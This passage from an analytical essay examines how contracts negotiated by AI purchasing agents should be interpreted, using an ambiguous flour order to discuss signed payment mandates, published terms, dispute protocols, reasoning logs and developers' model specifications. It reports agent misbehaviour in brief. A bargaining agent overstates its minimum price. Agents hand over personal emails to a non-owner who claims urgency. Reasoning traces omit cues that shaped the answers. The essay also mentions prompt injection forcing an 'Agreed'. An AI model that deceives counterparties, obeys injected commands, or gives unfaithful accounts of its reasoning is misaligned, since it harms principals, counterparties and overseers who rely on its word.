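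The misunderstandings Anthropic did find were between agents and their own principals. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, each person had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read and separately ranked ten books. In 61% of the possible pairs of those books, the agent picked the one its person preferred, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and much less because of how the agents traded.

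Researchers could test the flour problem directly at little expense. They could tell one agent that its principal uses metric tonnes and the other that its principal uses short tons, let them negotiate an order, and then ask each agent separately how many kilograms the truck will carry. Repeating this with different models would show how often the answers differ, and whether better models ask about the unit before they agree.

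## Signed mandates, published terms and reasoning logs as evidence of the deal

If Ana and the mill go to arbitration, each will need evidence of what the agents agreed, since neither was watching. Companies that build payment systems for AI agents already produce some of that evidence, mostly as signed records. These records are strong evidence of which words Ana approved and which words the mill sent, but neither side contests those words in the dispute over tons.

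### How a request becomes a signed order

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The Alliance is still developing its own specifications, with AP2 as one of the starting points.

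AP2 records a user's permission in mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user authorised. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. (Many articles still use the original names, Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which CMSWire's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2* explains.)

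Suppose Ana is at her desk when her agent finds flour. The order then goes through these steps:

1. Her agent puts together an order with the mill, and the mill signs a description of it, called the Checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model in it. Ana reads them there and approves, for example with a face scan.
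3. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates. Both contain a hash of the mill's Checkout, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can therefore reuse them for a different order.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to Ana's wallet provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the mill. The mill compares the mandate with the Checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks the payment.
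6. The mill and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent, including Ana's, as a possible attacker. A language model may draft a mandate, but ordinary code has to do all the checking.

Ana's "signature" may come from the company that provides her agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements, and in one of them the signing key belongs to that company, which signs after Ana approves the order on screen. If she later denies approving it, the mill has to rely on the company's systems to show that she did, and she may be blaming the same company for the mistake.

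### When the user is away

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol added support for payments made while the user is absent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale.

Ana would then sign in advance. Her agent first gives her its interpretation of her request, and she approves "open" mandates that set conditions, such as the items, the permitted sellers and the most she will pay. They also identify her agent's key, so no other program can use them. When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for that order. The mill receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the payment companies receive the open and closed Payment Mandates. Each recipient checks that the purchase meets Ana's conditions.

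If Ana's Payment Mandate set a maximum of $15,000, her wallet provider would have to refuse a payment of $16,000. This would happen before the mill received a token, so the mill would know not to load the truck. But if the agents had already exchanged "20 tons at $800" and "Agreed", the mill could argue that a contract existed before anyone checked a mandate. AP2 covers authorisation and payment, while other protocols cover the conversation beforehand. Ana and the mill could avoid the argument by agreeing that no order is final until the mandates pass their checks.

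The mill can also return an error that requires Ana to approve the actual order if it isn't sure that it can meet the conditions she signed, for instance because they don't identify a specific product. It could do the same if it was unsure which ton she meant, but it would first have to notice that the word was ambiguous.

Many orders won't have any of these records. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI agents, mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

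### Twenty of what

Suppose the agents had settled at $740 a ton while Ana was away. The total of $14,800 is within her limit, so every check passes, and the transaction leaves these records:

| Record | Who signs it | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Ana, or her agent's provider | The mill | "Bread flour, ton"; quantity 20; permitted sellers |
| Open Payment Mandate | Ana, or her agent's provider | Her wallet provider, the card network and the mill's payment processor | A maximum of $15,000 |
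| Checkout | The mill | Ana's agent | 20 of "Bread flour, ton" at $740; total $14,800 |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Ana's agent | The mill | The mill's Checkout and its hash |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Ana's agent | Her wallet provider, the card network and the mill's payment processor | $14,800 to the mill; the same hash |

All the signatures are valid and the hashes match, but none of the five records defines a ton. In a Checkout Mandate's conditions, an item has an identifier and a title, and the quantity is a whole number without a unit. Any information about size must come from the title, the product the identifier refers to, or the mill's Checkout, whose contents AP2 leaves to the commerce protocol.

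This works well for the women's size 9 sneaker in AP2's examples, because a pair is an unambiguous unit. It would also work for flour if the mill listed "Bread flour, 2,000 lb pallet" and Ana approved 20 of those. If the title is "Bread flour, ton", her signature proves only that she approved the word "ton", which is ambiguous.

AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars.

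According to its introduction, AP2 provides "proof of intent" from the user, but the specification's section on disputes treats verified mandates only as evidence of what the user and the other participants *saw*. Ana and the mill both saw "20" and "Bread flour, ton".

The mandates also leave out the bargaining. If Ana's agent mentioned kilograms early on, the five records might not show it, although a court would find that remark more useful than anything in the table. So somebody has to keep the messages too. AP2 doesn't even set rules for how long anyone must keep the mandates.

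### Preserving the terms

Published terms can supply a definition that the order lacks. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presented an open standard for finding and preserving the terms that govern an AI agent's purchase. The association runs the standard with Integra Ledger, the technology company that created it.

A seller puts a small file linking to its terms at a standard location on its website. Before Ana's agent commits, it downloads the terms for the transaction, calculates their hash and compares it with the hash the seller quoted. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent goes ahead. The payment record then includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the hash from its copy and show that this was the document in force.

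Suppose the mill's terms didn't mention weights on the day of the sale, and the owner added "a ton is 2,000 pounds" after Ana complained. Her copy would match the recorded hash, and the new version wouldn't. But if the terms had included the definition at the time of the sale, the mill could prove it. Ana would then have had reason to know the mill's unit, which would probably decide the case in the mill's favour.

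A pre-launch preview of the Legal Context Protocol describes four levels. At the first, the agent can find the terms. The second adds the hash, the third adds the buyer's digital signature on the hash, and the fourth adds arrangements for resolving disputes.

Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* is too confident when it says that going ahead after finding the terms counts as "affirmative consent". Its *Appendix E* acknowledges that courts developed this kind of acceptance for people, and that no binding decision settles whether an agent's purchase on such terms commits its principal. It adds that without a hash, the advantage goes to whichever side kept better records, usually the larger one.

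According to the American Arbitration Association, the standard proves what the terms were. It doesn't tell the parties what terms to choose, can't block a bad deal, and doesn't make an agreement enforceable, so a court still has to decide whether the terms bind anyone. The appendix likewise leaves an agent's authority to existing law. It doesn't claim that the agent understood the terms, and offers a reliable record as a substitute for asking whether it did. In the flour deal, that substitute works only if the document defines a ton.

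### Disputes a program can settle

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for deals between AI agents. It starts from the fact that proof of what an agent did doesn't prove that it did the right thing. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that Stone, from the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It isn't a standard, and it expires in March 2027.

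Stone calls a dispute "cryptographic" if a program can settle it from the signed records, such as a broken signature, a permission the user had already revoked, or a purchase outside the mandate. Stone doesn't allow these disputes to go to arbitration. "Semantic" disputes, such as those over quality or an ambiguous order, must go to arbitrators. If Ana had signed a $15,000 limit and her agent had spent $16,000, a program could settle that dispute, but the dispute over tons would need an arbitrator. According to data Stone cites, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on ambiguous specifications.

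Buyers can turn some semantic disputes into cryptographic ones by adding tests that a program can run on delivery. If Ana's order had required a net weight of at least 20,000 kg, the reading from the mill's scales would have settled the dispute. But she would have had to think of the unit in advance. Stone reports two estimates of the chance that a typical order would have good enough tests, 25% and 35–45%. Both are guesses from AI agents in a brainstorming session, but it is reasonable to worry that many orders would lack such tests.

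The process could also be expensive for Ana. A dispute over a $16,000 purchase would go to human arbitrators, with a filing fee of 10% of the transaction, up to $1,000. She would have to pay $1,000 to dispute $1,485 of flour, and would forfeit at least half of the fee if she lost.

In Stone's worked example, a business sends an agent to book a hotel room in "Portland", meaning Portland, Oregon, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine, for $250. The business files its mandate and the agent's reasoning trace as evidence. The arbitrators find that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the business had meant Oregon. They return $175 to the business and leave the hotel's side $75.

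This result is strange. Under the rules of interpretation that courts use, the hotel would lose money only if it knew or should have known that the guest wanted Oregon, and nothing in the example suggests either. The hotel offered a room in Maine, and the agent booked it. The misunderstanding was between the business and its own agent, yet the hotel's side loses 70% of the price over an intention it couldn't see. If arbitrators decided the flour case this way, the mill would have to worry about every buyer's private instructions.

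### What an agent did and why it did it

The reasoning trace in the hotel case is a different kind of evidence from the mandate. Hoffman separates two things that people call an agent's log. A *provenance record* shows, with times and signatures, what the agent was told, what it was allowed to do, which tools it used and what it agreed to. Hoffman thinks the technology for this is well along in development. A *fidelity record* would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did, and he isn't sure one exists for most of today's models.

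Hoffman's main evidence is a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers planted cues that changed a model's answers, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues only about a quarter of the time. That model is now several generations old, so the figure isn't a good estimate for current agents. Hoffman doesn't assume newer models will be better, because incentives can push a model's reasoning out of the visible text.

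Anthropic's test found that models leave things out of their written reasoning, so if the mill's agent never mentioned kilograms there, that is weak evidence that the remark had no effect on it. A trace that includes "the buyer probably means metric tonnes" is much better evidence that the agent had reached that conclusion, even if, like the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' study, it didn't reliably act on the information it had. A court should therefore give more weight to what a trace contains than to what it omits.

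An explanation requested months later is even worse evidence, because the agent composes it anew instead of remembering. Hoffman is nearly as sceptical of the original traces, because witness testimony and admissions assume there is a fixed fact to recover. But a trace from before the deal is at least a fixed text that nobody wrote with the dispute in mind.

### Agreeing to keep the logs out

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause to keep this material out of disputes over meaning. The signed order becomes conclusive evidence of the terms. Prompts, settings, logs and reasoning traces aren't part of the agreement, and neither side may demand them or use them to interpret it. The clause still allows such evidence for these purposes:

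- to prove fraud, or that a party deliberately made its agent produce or conceal a record;
- to show whether the signed order is genuine and complete;
- to decide whether an agent acted within its authority;
- to show that the contract is invalid on grounds the parties can't waive, such as illegality;
- to comply with a disclosure order or duty that the court won't limit.

Under this clause, an arbitrator could use Ana's instruction to her agent to decide whether the agent had authority to spend $16,000, but not to decide what "20 tons" meant.

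Such a clause makes sense because neither side saw the other's logs when the agents agreed, so neither relied on them. Searching the logs would also cost a lot for a dispute over $1,485, and they may contain secrets such as Ana's price limit. If arbitrators gave weight to logs as evidence of meaning, firms would start producing logs that favor their own reading. The mill, for example, could tell its agent to write "ton means short ton" in its reasoning on every order.

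The people harmed are those whose mistakes the other side exploited. Suppose the mill's agent worked out that Ana meant metric tonnes and then carefully avoided the word "kilogram". Her meaning should govern, but her best proof is in the mill's logs. The fraud exception would help her if the mill's owner had told the agent to do this. It probably wouldn't if the agent did it unprompted, because no person intended to deceive her. The exception for invalid contracts probably wouldn't help either, because parties can usually agree on who bears the risk of a mistake.

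The draft is also unclear about messages between the agents. It replaces their earlier communications as a source of terms, and it excludes "intermediate output" from the agreement. The mill could argue that these provisions rule out the remark about kilograms. Ana could answer that the remark wasn't a private log, since the mill's software received it, and that she is using it only to explain the word "ton". A firm that adopts the clause should state that messages between the agents remain admissible.

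A narrower clause would address most of the problems on both sides. It would stop each party from using its own agent's logs to prove what it meant, and would exclude all explanations produced after the deal. It would still let Ana use the mill's earlier logs to show that the mill's agent had noticed the misunderstanding, perhaps with the arbitrator reading them privately first. The mill would then gain nothing from having its agent write convenient notes. But the mill might stop keeping logs, so the clause would also have to require both sides to keep them for a fixed period.

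### Showing the mandate to the mill

The mill could avoid some of these disputes if it saw more of what Ana had authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, was working on a way for participants in a payment to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. EMVCo has released a draft of the framework for comment.

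What the mill sees before it commits can affect what Ana's words mean. If her Checkout Mandate listed "flour, metric ton of 1,000 kg" and the mill's software checked the mandate before completing the order, a reasonable seller in the mill's position would know she meant a metric ton, even if nobody at the mill had read the mandate.

AP2 requires agents to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the other side needs to check the purchase. If Ana had approved three mills, her agent would show this mill only the mill's own name. The other two names would appear as hashes, and the system may add decoys so that the mill can't count her alternatives. She could later reveal the hidden entries and prove that she signed them before the deal. That would be strong evidence of what she privately wanted, but it shouldn't count against the mill, which saw only unreadable hashes.

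Her price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the mill doesn't normally receive. But some sellers process their own payments, so they would see the limit. Also, in AP2's example of a purchase made while the user is away, the payment token that passes through the seller contains the Payment Mandates, so the limit stays private only if the seller can't read them.

If the mill did see the limit, Ana could pay more. Suppose the mill would accept as little as $700 a ton, or $14,000 in all. With her limit hidden, the total could be anywhere from $14,000 to $15,000. A mill that knew the limit could hold out for $15,000, up to $1,000 more than she might otherwise pay. A seller's agent might not get all of that, since knowing the buyer's limit helped sellers much more in Zhu and colleagues' experiment than in Miceli-Barone and colleagues'.

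In return, showing the mill the limit would stop it from relying on apparent authority for orders above $15,000. Ana can get nearly the same protection by letting her wallet provider check the limit and agreeing with the mill that no order is final until the payment passes. She has no such reason to hide the unit.

AP2 has no standard condition for weight, but it lets developers define new ones. Someone could write a condition requiring a net weight of 20,000 kg, and the mill's software would then have to reject an order for 18,144 kg. If the software didn't recognise the condition, AP2 would require it to treat the condition as failed. The mill could then ask Ana to approve the order herself, preferably on a screen that showed the weight in kilograms.

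## The case for public meaning between agents, and the objections

Ana's agent has to work out what she wants, and it also has to write messages that a stranger will act on. The following proposal gives each job its own rule:

- When an AI agent decides what to do, it follows what its principal meant, and it asks if it can't tell.
- When it writes to another party or that party's agent, its words bind the principal by their public meaning. That is what a reasonable trader would understand after receiving every message that reached the other side's software.

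Public meaning includes more than dictionary meaning. Trade usage, earlier orders and the remark about kilograms all count, because they were available to the mill. Ana's instruction and her agent's own reading of the words don't count. As under section 201, a party that knew what the other side meant can't rely on the public meaning. The proposal doesn't change the rules on attribution, authority, fraud or illegal terms.

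Ana's agent therefore has to translate. If she types "20 tons" and means tonnes, the agent must write "20,000 kg" to an Ohio mill to follow her meaning. If it writes "20 tons" instead, it has failed her, but the mill can still hold her to short tons.

### The argument

The argument for the second rule has four premises:

1. The other side sees the words and can't see the private intent behind them.
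2. The principal can usually prevent a mismatch between the two more cheaply than the other side can.
3. If private intent decided what the words bound a party to, that party could escape a deal when prices moved against it.
4. Traders who expect such escapes make fewer deals or charge more for them.

The first premise is nearly always true of instructions, though Ana can choose to show the mill part of hers.

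The second premise is strongest for things only Ana knows, such as her price limit. She can set a spending control once, while the mill would have to ask every customer whether some hidden limit applied. The premise is weaker for "ton", because the mill knows which ton it sells and could put "2,000 lb" in its listing once for all its customers. On Cohen's account, the traditional objective theory compares what the speaker did to mislead the listener with how the listener responded. That comparison won't always favour the listener. The second premise is a good reason to ignore what Ana kept to herself, but it doesn't show that the mill should win every argument about an ambiguous word.

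For the third premise, suppose the agents agree on Monday at $800 a ton, and by Thursday, with the truck on its way, flour costs $650. Ana could buy 20 tons elsewhere for $13,000 and save $3,000. If a difference in private meaning cancels the deal, she can get out of it without lying, because she really did mean metric tonnes. If the price had stayed at $800, she might never have bothered about the missing 9% of the flour, but now she has a reason to.

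If flour had gone up to $950 instead, Ana would have kept quiet and the mill's owner would have raised the misunderstanding. Under a private-meaning rule, an ambiguous deal is safe only while the price stays roughly where it was.

### What a chance of escape costs

Suppose the flour costs the mill $14,000 to make and deliver, so the mill gains $2,000 if the $16,000 deal stands. If Ana gets out of the deal after shipment, the mill has to spend $2,000 hauling the flour home and resell it at the lower price of $13,000. It ends up with $11,000 and loses $3,000.

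If p is the chance that she escapes, the mill's expected gain is $2,000 × (1 − p) − $3,000 × p, or $2,000 − $5,000p. This is positive only if p is below 40%. If p is higher, a mill that cares only about its average result shouldn't deal.

Even a smaller chance that a buyer escapes the deal raises the price. If that chance is p, the mill has to add $5,000p ÷ (1 − p) to the bill to bring its expected gain back to $2,000, because it collects the extra only from buyers who don't escape.

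| Chance of escape | Expected gain at $16,000 | Extra charge to restore $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,950 | $51 |
| 5% | $1,750 | $263 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $556 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 40% | $0 | $3,333 |

At 10%, the flour costs about $28 a ton more. Buyers who would never use the escape pay this too, because the mill can't tell which buyers they are. If the flour is worth $16,400 to a baker, she would buy it at $16,000 but not at $16,556, so the higher price loses the $2,400 that she and the mill would have gained between them.

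Her leaving also raises the surcharge for those who stay. If 10 buyers in 100 would escape and 20 honest ones leave because of the surcharge, 10 of the remaining 80 would escape. The chance of escape rises to 12.5% and the surcharge to $714, which may drive away a few more honest buyers.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because the mill could also protect itself by demanding payment in advance or phoning each buyer before loading. If a call costs $20 and prevents most escapes, a sensible mill would call rather than charge $556. But if a company's agent makes 12,000 purchases in a weekend, the company would have to take 12,000 calls, which it used an agent to avoid, and its suppliers would spend $240,000 making them.

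Part of the mill's $3,000 loss is Ana's gain, since she buys cheaper flour elsewhere. The $2,000 of haulage is pure waste, and so is the value lost when deals never happen.

The proposal also has a cost for people who honestly meant something else. If one order in 100 had a mismatch like Ana's, worth $1,485, the average cost would be about $15 an order. Nobody has measured how often agents' deals contain such mismatches, or how often people would use an escape, so the comparison relies on guesses. But the surcharge would fall to $15 only if escapes were very rare, around 0.3% of orders.

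### An earlier argument about agents' messages

Computer scientists argued about private and public meaning long before language models could bargain. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996, wrote a common language for software agents from different makers. Every message had a type, such as "inform", "request", "propose" or "accept-proposal". FIPA took the idea from philosophers who pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising or ordering.

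FIPA defined the message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent could properly "inform" another that flour was in stock only if it believed this, didn't think the other agent already had a view on it, and intended the other agent to come to believe it. An agent used "accept-proposal" to tell another that it intended the other to carry out the proposed action on the stated conditions. If Ana's agent had sent that message without the intention, it would have broken the standard, but the mill would have had no way to find out.

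Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) to standards that depend on the sender's beliefs and intentions. Agents in an open market come from different companies, which won't let outsiders inspect their programs, so nobody outside can check whether an agent complies with such a standard. He also thought it unrealistic to require sincerity of agents that trade against each other.

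Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create. In notation that he and others developed later, a commitment has four parts: who is committed, to whom, on what condition, and to do what. The mill's offer would be C(mill, Ana, Ana pays $16,000, mill delivers 20 tons). Once Ana has paid, the mill owes her the flour. Ana can release the mill from this, but the mill can't release itself by changing its mind. An arbitrator can decide whether both sides performed from just the messages, the bank record and the weighbridge ticket, without knowing what either program believed.

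Singh's objection is stronger for language models. Some agents of the 1990s kept explicit lists of beliefs and goals, which at least their own programmers could read. A language model has no such list, so even Ana's vendor would struggle to say whether her agent "intended" the purchase. The mill also can't see what Ana herself meant, a second problem that FIPA's definitions didn't address.

FIPA messages carried a useful label that distinguished a proposal from a question. When agents write ordinary sentences instead, the reader has to guess which one "We could do 20 tons at $800" is. A marketplace could bring the labels back by requiring agents to mark each binding offer and acceptance, while leaving the rest of the conversation unrestricted.

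The commitment C(mill, Ana, …) records that the mill owes 20 tons, but it doesn't define a ton. FIPA messages had a separate field in which the sender named the vocabulary that defined the message's words. Two agents that both named a vocabulary in which a ton is 1,000 kg could not have had this dispute.

Riedl and Desai complain that computer science neglects third parties. Singh's work is an exception because it deals with commitments, which are always made to another party. But most of the research that shaped today's models concerned how well they serve their users.

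### Users who can't watch their agents

The second premise assumes that Ana has some control over her agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that users can't observe or change the model's weights, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters. If Ana can't supervise the agent, holding her to whatever it writes seems harsh.

But the mill has even less control over Ana's agent than she does. She chose the agent, gave it the job and could have capped its spending. She runs a business and can shop around for a vendor that accepts some responsibility. Cheong and colleagues also point out that agents now confirm bookings, place holds and make statements for their users, and that other people rely on these.

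This reply is much less convincing for a household. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. If that was the shop's ordinary price, the shop did nothing wrong and shouldn't have to take the eggs back. But the shopper could hardly have prevented the purchase. The bot's vendor could have, so the vendor should bear the loss. Unless the law stops vendors from excluding liability, public meaning will leave some consumers paying for mistakes they couldn't have avoided.

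A short right to cancel would help them at little cost to sellers, if it ends before the goods ship. In the flour calculation, the mill lost $3,000 entirely because the buyer got out of the deal after shipment. A shop that learns within an hour that nobody wanted the eggs loses the sale but can put them back on the shelf.

A court can refuse to enforce an unlawful term even when its public meaning is clear. Hoffman expects cases in which consumers' agents accept warranty disclaimers that lack the disclosures federal law requires, or terms that break state laws on unfair and deceptive practices. The penalties apply per violation, so a seller that got thousands of agents to accept the same unlawful term could owe a great deal.

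### When a log proves what someone meant

Courts distrust private intent partly because people who regret a deal can lie about what they meant. But Ana's typed instruction was timestamped before the price moved, and if her company's recipes are all in kilograms, nobody will seriously doubt that she meant metric tonnes. An objector could fairly ask why a court should ignore an intention she can prove.

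Good records do weaken the third premise. Suppose that, of every 100 buyers, the 10 who would escape include 7 who invent a misunderstanding and 3 who have a real one. If logs exposed all 7, the mill's surcharge would fall from $556 to $155.

Logs can't prevent the remaining disputes, because in a real misunderstanding both sides' logs are accurate. Proof that arrives after the dispute has started also comes too late to help a seller who had to decide on Monday whether to load a truck.

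Ana could even use a truthful log to create a way out of her contracts. She could write "metric" in every instruction but let her agent say only "tons" to the mills, then produce the genuine instruction when prices fall and withhold it when they rise.

Hoffman describes the confusion that could follow when a deal negotiated by two agents breaks down. The parties will have the published terms, the changes their agents negotiated, the agents' logs and the platform's settings, with no standard way to decide which of these is the agreement. The public-meaning proposal narrows the list by counting only what passed between the two sides. Anything either side kept to itself could be used only to prove something like the other's knowledge of a mistake. The proposal doesn't settle whether an arbitration clause in the published terms also covers changes the agents made later, so the parties have to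 specify that in writing.

### Codes that only two agents know

Agents that often deal with each other may develop a shorthand. After a year of weekly orders, Ana's agent might write "usual, double" and the mill's agent might send 40 tons. A miller who saw only that message would not know what it meant, so public meaning can look like the wrong test here.

The proposal handles this case easily, because its reasonable trader has received the whole year's messages, and a meaning both sides shared would govern anyway.

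The question is harder if the principals don't know the code. Suppose the agents start writing "20 tons" for 20 of the mill's 950 kg bags, since bags are what the warehouse loads. Neither Ana nor the mill's owner adopted this usage. For a year she receives 19,000 kg each time and pays without complaint. Then a new warehouse manager sends 20 short tons, about 856 kg less. A court would probably hold the mill to 20 bags. Her year of accepted deliveries is public in the relevant sense, because both businesses had the delivery notes even if nobody studied them.

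A bank that lends Ana money against the order, by contrast, has seen one document with "20 tons" on it and none of the history. The code shouldn't bind the bank, which relied on the ordinary word just as the mill relies on Ana's. Agents that use a shorthand could avoid both problems by keeping a list of its terms that their principals and anyone who later relies on the order can read.

### Readings that only models share

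Public meaning faces a different difficulty if both agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training. Both might take the invented phrase "priority milling" to mean that the mill will grind Ana's flour within 48 hours, although no miller would read it that way. If a court insists on a trader's reading, it may create a dispute over a phrase that both agents understood in the same way.

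Much depends on whether the agents' reading reached the people they act for. If Ana's agent told her "they'll mill it within 48 hours", and the mill's agent put the same deadline in the production schedule, both businesses have acted on one meaning. A court can enforce that meaning because the parties adopted it, even though it started in a model.

If the reading stayed inside the software, there is less reason to respect it. The deadline would bind people who had never heard of it, only because the two products they bought happened to use the same reading.

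The objection has force when no trader has any reading of the term to offer. A court may then have to choose between the models' reading of 48 hours and no term at all. Treating the models' shared reading as evidence that either side can contest seems better than throwing out an otherwise sensible deal.

Agents can prevent nearly all of this by restating any phrase they invent in ordinary terms before they close the deal. For example, "milling finishes within 48 hours of the order" means the same thing to a model, a miller and an arbitrator.

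### A stronger agent on the other side

Public meaning might also favor the side with the better agent, because that agent can choose wording that sounds harmless but costs the other side money. The mill's agent might write "$800 a ton, pallets extra at list price". If the flour comes on 20 pallets at $45 each, that adds $900. A weak buyer's agent may accept without calculating the extra charge, and Ana then owes $16,900 instead of $16,000.

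Some versions of this trick fail under the proposal. The mill's agent might write "$800 a ton, all in" and later point to a pallet charge deep in the mill's standard terms. But the proposal reads the offer as a reasonable trader would, not literally, and a reasonable trader would take "all in" to include the pallets. The mill also can't rely on the public meaning if its agent knew that Ana's side had misread the offer.

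The same goes for acceptances that a party obtains by manipulating the software. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents gave away 124 emails containing sensitive personal data because someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In one case, the agent recognised that it should consult its owner but complied anyway. A hidden command could probably make such an agent write "Agreed" too. A mill that planted the command knows that the answer doesn't express Ana's consent, so it has no honest reliance to protect.

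The plain pallet clause is still a problem for public meaning. Its meaning was clear and it reached Ana's agent, so she is bound by it, even though it was a bad deal that a better agent would have refused. People with weaker agents tend to get worse terms without noticing, so losses like this will fall mostly on them.

A private-meaning rule would free Ana from paying for the pallets, but it would do little to protect weaker parties in general. A stronger party whose agent checks flour prices every minute could claim a misunderstanding whenever the price moved against it, so it would also benefit from the rule, and probably more often. Rules against unconscionable terms are a better tool because courts can use them to judge the bargain's content without changing what its words mean. But they catch only extreme cases, so they wouldn't help Ana with a $900 charge for pallets.

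### What developers ask of their models

The proposal works better if agents are honest with the other side and careful about what their own side means. Developers largely determine both traits when they train the models.

The usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't clearly protect the mill. In Riedl and Desai's summary, honesty includes expressing uncertainty "without misleading the user", and the mill isn't the user. They want developers to widen honesty and harmlessness so that an agent also discloses whom it acts for.

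*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses the case where Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be hostile. Claude doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, and should treat them as information.

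OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. Two of them are relevant to the mill. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. These values are broader than Anthropic's sentence on negotiation. They cover the mill as one of the people affected, and leave more to the model's judgment about what flour-trading norms require.

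Anthropic and OpenAI take similar positions on an agent's duty to its own principal. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous, and not to make too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what the user really wants. OpenAI also wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to seek clarification when they need it. Either set of rules would support an agent that stopped to ask Ana which ton she meant.

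Suppose the mill asks for Ana's highest price. Claude could decline to answer, because it doesn't represent the mill, but inventing a $14,000 limit would be dishonest. OpenAI's model should behave the same way. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec tells it not to give away private information when it draws on what it knows about a user, and a false figure would conflict with the value of honesty.

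Silence about a mistake is a harder case. If the mill's agent has worked out that Ana means metric tonnes, it can write "Agreed, 20 tons" without stating anything false. An agent that was considerate or cared about those affected would surely mention the unit. But the mill's owner might have told the agent never to raise units with customers. Anthropic asks Claude to follow unusual instructions from a business if they plausibly have a legitimate reason and little potential for harm, and keeping chats short would be such a reason. Claude would then have to notice that the instruction does real damage in this conversation, which is a lot to expect of a sales agent.

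OpenAI has also added a rule that a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must count as well. The rule matters to anyone who relies on an agent's "Agreed". An agent that took the flour negotiation for an exercise might accept a price without meaning it, as Zehmer claimed to have done when he sold his farm, and the mill would have no way to tell.

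Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models don't always behave as described. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but adds on its *Claude's Constitution* page that training is difficult and Claude may fall short of that vision. OpenAI concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In the bargaining experiments, one Claude seller overstated its minimum price by about a dollar, which was dishonest to the buyer even though the sum was small.

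Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A vendor could build a negotiating product on a model with quite different training, and the mill usually wouldn't know which model was writing to it. So the mill can't treat either document as a promise about the messages it receives. A buyer's vendor could promise, for instance, that its agent always states quantities in kilograms or pounds and never claims an approval it doesn't have, and could accept liability to sellers if the agent does otherwise.
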